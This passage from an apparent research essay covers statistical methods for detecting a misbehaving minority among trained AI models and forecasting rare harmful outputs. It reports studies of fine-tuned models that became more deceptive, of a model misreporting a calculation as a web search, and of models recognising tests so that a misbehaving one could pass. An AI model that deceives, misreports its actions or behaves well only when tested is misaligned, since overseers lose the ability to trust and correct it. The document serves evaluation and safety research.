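If deception rises from 50% to 60% of answers, for example, the change is 0.2.

The single rate was a good guide to the overall amount of misalignment. Its rank correlation with the average change across the eight behaviours was 0.84. Pairs of models with identical rates typically differed by 0.041 in that average, compared with 0.243 for pairs with different rates.

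The average misalignment rate was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median largest difference within a pair was 0.28, four times what Domingues and colleagues would expect from measurement noise. Deception accounted for most of the large disagreements. Models fine-tuned on one set of misleading mathematics answers had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard questions, but their average change in deception was 0.31.

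Part of the mismatch may arise because the single rate describes a model after fine-tuning, while the eight scores describe how much it changed. AI judges also make mistakes. Even so, a difference four times the noise level is strong evidence that models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways.

Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with only one random seed. Any two of the trained models therefore differ in their starting model, their training data or both, and the experiment cannot show whether repeated runs with the same starting model and data would differ as much.

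## How to detect a misbehaving minority

To find a misbehaving minority, an evaluator needs a table with one row per member, showing how many tests the member took and how many it misbehaved in. All the statistical methods below start from this table. The simplest methods only display the table and work with any number of members, while a statistical test of whether the members form two separate groups may need a hundred members or more.

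### Results for each member

The easiest step is to publish the table of each member's misbehaviour rate, along with the highest rate and an upper quantile, such as the rate that 95% of members do not exceed. In population B, where ten models in 100 misbehave half the time, this quantile is 50%. With only eight members, a high quantile is nearly the same as the maximum.

The worst result tends to overstate how much that member misbehaves, because the member with the most recorded misbehaviour often misbehaved more than usual in its tests by chance. Giving the worst few members a fresh set of tests corrects for this.

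Simple rules for flagging outliers can fail in small populations. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model, and flagged a run if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This flagged two runs of the largest model, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. But an outlier inflates the standard deviation. In a population of five, no member can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, so the rule would never flag anything.

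Detection also requires the population to include a bad member. If a share q of training runs turn out badly, the chance that n independent runs include at least one bad run is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of runs that turn out badly | Members needed for a 95% chance of including one | Chance with eight members |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 90% |
| 10% | 29 | 57% |
| 5% | 59 | 34% |
| 1% | 299 | 8% |

Finding no misbehaviour in eight members is weak reassurance. Even if 31% of training runs produced a misbehaving model, all eight would behave well about one time in 20. This calculation also assumes that the members are independent, so eight models that population-based training copied from one ancestor count as one run.

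The number of tests per member depends on how far apart the two rates are. Suppose that good members misbehave in 5% of tests and bad ones in 50%, and that the evaluator flags any member that misbehaves at least three times in 12 tests. The chance of flagging a good member is

1 − 0.95¹² − 12(0.05)(0.95¹¹) − 66(0.05²)(0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.020.

A bad member goes undetected if it misbehaves no more than twice, which has a probability of (1 + 12 + 66)/2¹², or 0.019. With 12 tests, the rule therefore misses about 2% of bad members and wrongly flags about 2% of good ones, or about two in a population of 100 good members. With 20 tests and a threshold of five, it misses 0.6% of bad members and wrongly flags 0.3% of good ones.

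Testing 29 members 20 times each takes only 580 tests, which cost very little compared with training 29 large models. Detecting smaller differences takes many more tests. Separating a rate of 10% from one of 5% with error rates of 2% requires about 450 tests per member.

### Differences beyond sampling noise

Members with the same true rate will still get different results by chance. If every member misbehaves with probability μ on each of n independent tests, the number of misbehaviours per member follows a binomial distribution with variance nμ(1 − μ). A larger observed variance across members suggests that their true rates differ.

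The beta-binomial model describes this extra variation in two steps. It first draws a rate for each member from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then draws the member's test results using that rate. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) writes the model with a mean μ and a concentration φ:

member's rate ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ).

When φ is large, all members have nearly the same rate and the model approaches the ordinary binomial. When φ is small, they differ widely. The variance of the counts is

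nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)/(φ + 1)].

With 20 tests per member, the variance is 0.95 in population A, where every model has a rate of 5%, and 9.5 in population B. The tenfold difference corresponds to a φ of about 1.1. In practice, a program finds the μ and φ that make the observed counts most probable, then checks whether they fit the counts clearly better than a single shared rate does.

Eight members can be enough for such a comparison. Suppose each takes 20 tests, and one misbehaves ten times while the other seven never do. If all eight had the same rate of misbehaviour, the ten cases would fall at random among the 160 tests, and the chance of one member receiving all ten would be less than one in a billion.

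An evaluator can also add tests and see whether the differences shrink. Noise falls with the square root of the number of tests. In their study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between runs also shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions.

Ignoring real variation can cause large errors. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined differences between programming problems rather than between models. It ran 16 language models five times each and predicted the share of problems that a model would solve in all five runs. Treating all problems as equally hard gave an average error of about 34 percentage points. A beta-binomial model reduced this to 2.3 points using two of the runs and 1.5 using three. Those runs were among the five being predicted, so the errors on new runs would probably be larger.

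The analysis can go wrong if members take different tests, since a member with harder tests will look worse. Scoring errors can also mislead, and asking the same AI judge again may not remove them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a beta-binomial model because repeated judgments from one language model are correlated.

A good beta-binomial fit also does not show that there are two groups. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as population B would put about 8% of members at rates between 10% and 50%, where B has none.

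### Testing for two groups

The dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It takes one number per member, such as a misbehaviour rate, and plots the share of members at or below each value. For n members, this plot is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each member's value. The test then finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to the staircase. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the curve and the staircase.

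The dip test returns the dip and a p-value. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, compared the dip with the dips of samples from a uniform distribution, the single-peaked shape that is hardest to tell from two peaks in large samples. A small p-value means that a single-peaked distribution would rarely produce such a large dip.

The dip test needs many members or a wide gap between groups. Maechler and Ringach (2025) note in *Package {diptest}* that the test is impossible with three or fewer values, because the dip is always the same. In their example, with 50 values from each of two bell curves whose means are three standard deviations apart, the result is usually not significant. With 31,000 values, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test became reliable at a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations.

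Small minorities are especially hard for the dip test to detect. If the majority has a single peak, the dip cannot exceed half the minority's share, apart from sampling noise. In the example of seven clean members and one bad one, the dip is 1/16, the lowest value possible with eight members. After 20 tests per member, population B would have a dip of about 0.02. Significance with 100 members requires about 0.05, so the test would usually miss population B. It did detect the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found among 80 training runs.

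Comparing mixtures is better suited to small groups. The input is again the table of counts, and the two-group model gives the probability of k misbehaviours in n tests as

P(k) = (1 − q) Bin(k; n, p₁) + q Bin(k; n, p₂),

where q is the minority's share, p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, and Bin is the ordinary binomial probability. A program estimates all three numbers and compares the fit with that of a simpler model. One common measure is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the basis of the AICc score that Elmer and colleagues used for crater-lake fish. It equals twice the number of parameters minus twice the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives the data, and lower is better.

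For the eight members above, a two-group model fits 37 points better than a single shared rate, but only 1.5 points better than a beta-binomial model. The beta-binomial is better by about 2 on AICc, which corrects for small samples. The data therefore show clearly that the members differ, but not whether they form two groups. With ten such members among 100, the two-group model would typically fit more than 20 points better than the beta-binomial.

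The standard tables for comparing the fits of two models do not apply when comparing a one-group model with a two-group mixture, because the second group's average has no meaning if that group has no members. Frankland and Zumbo (2009), in *Quantifying Bimodality Part 2*, instead simulated how much better two normal distributions fit than one. Small samples can also suggest a second group by chance. In simulations for *The Bimodality Index*, false discoveries almost disappeared when samples from a single normal distribution contained at least 200 values.

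### Two groups with one peak, and one group that looks like two

The distribution of a trait across two different groups can have a single peak. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, tested the textbook claim that a graph of men's and women's heights has two peaks. In US survey data, men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of just under 3 inches. The combined curve has one peak because the averages are only 5.2 inches apart, and a second peak would require a gap of about 6.1 inches.

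When two equally large normal groups have the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has two peaks only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations. At that distance, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint between the means, so their sum has a valley there. If the means are closer, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint and the sum has its only peak there.

Groups of unequal size need a wider gap to show two peaks. Schilling and colleagues calculated about 2.4 standard deviations for a 40:60 split and 2.7 for 30:70. The same kind of calculation gives 3.3 for a 10% minority and 4.1 for a 1% minority. Closer groups look like one peak with a long tail, and an evaluator who looks only for a second peak could dismiss the members in that tail. A population with no separate groups can also have a few dangerous members at one end.

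The opposite mistake is to see two groups where there is only one. Misbehaviour rates often pile up near zero and tail off to the right, and two normal distributions usually fit such a shape better than one. The bimodality coefficient, which is calculated from a distribution's skewness and the weight of its tails, can also mislead. Researchers usually treat values above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks, but an exponential distribution has a single peak, at zero, and scores 0.556.

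Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, compared the bimodality coefficient with the dip test and a comparison of mixture models. *Good things peak in pairs* cites their work, concludes that neither the coefficient nor the dip test is perfectly sensitive and specific, and recommends using both.

Chance can also create peaks. A 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height shows two peaks, but all the students were men.

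### Forecasting rare behaviour from limited tests

Recent methods make it easier to estimate how often a single model does something rare. They can reduce the work of testing each model in a population, but they do not estimate how many of the models misbehave.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that each test query would draw out a harmful response. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. Extending the line predicts how likely the most dangerous query in a larger set is to draw out a harmful response.

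Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing out harm, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The straight line then predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and one in 60 for the most dangerous in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that test queries resemble those the model will receive after release.

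In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of responses needed for each query. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then corrected the resulting bias by weighting each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

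Testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Angell and colleagues took a small Llama model's most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Their method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and they tested only small models without extended reasoning.

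An outside evaluator without access to the weights could use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). It starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and repeats. If a tenth of prompts pass each of three successive thresholds, the estimated probability of passing all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. In tests on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as few as 200 evaluations were enough. However, the tests measured only overlong and repetitive output, and the probabilities do not estimate rates in ordinary use because the prompts were artificial.

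OpenAI has tested forecasts of misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time.

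For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

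### Limits of testing

The main obstacle to studying a population is training enough models. Because of computing costs, van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Fine-tuning is cheaper but can still require many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and found that the random seed mattered more than any change to the data or training recipe. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

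No statistical method can find behaviour that the tests do not elicit. In the Greek experiment, three seeds reasoned in Greek equally consistently, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. An evaluator who checked only the language would have concluded that the models were alike. The wording of a test can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues asked one Qwen model for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated chance of a harmful answer was 0.02% for the original wording and 45% for a paraphrase that used no special trick.

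If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, even a test of one million simulated conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure.

Misbehaving models that recognise a test and behave well during it will look like the rest of the population in the results. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this and two other measures of test awareness. Realistic tests reduce the problem, but they draw on ordinary use and will rarely include the unusual situations in which a minority might misbehave.

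### When only a few runs exist

Three runs will usually miss a 10% minority, so no analysis of those runs can show that the training method is safe. Several easy steps would still help.

The developer can give every run the same tests, at least 20 for each important kind of misbehaviour, and publish the results by run and by test item. If one run misbehaves often and the others rarely, comparing the counts will usually reveal it. Item-by-item results can reveal differences that don't appear in the counts. In the PolyPythias experiments, models of the same size had similar accuracy on most tasks but agreed only moderately on individual answers.

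Repeating only the final stage of training takes much less compute than repeating all of it. Ten fine-tuning runs from one base model would have a 65% chance of including a bad outcome that occurs in 10% of such runs, but they could not reveal differences that arise earlier in training. Training many small models can help identify traits that vary between seeds, but Zhao and colleagues found that the conditions that produce two clusters change with model size, so a clean result in small models may not hold for larger ones.

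Testing the exact model that the developer plans to release remains affordable in every case, including after each retraining.
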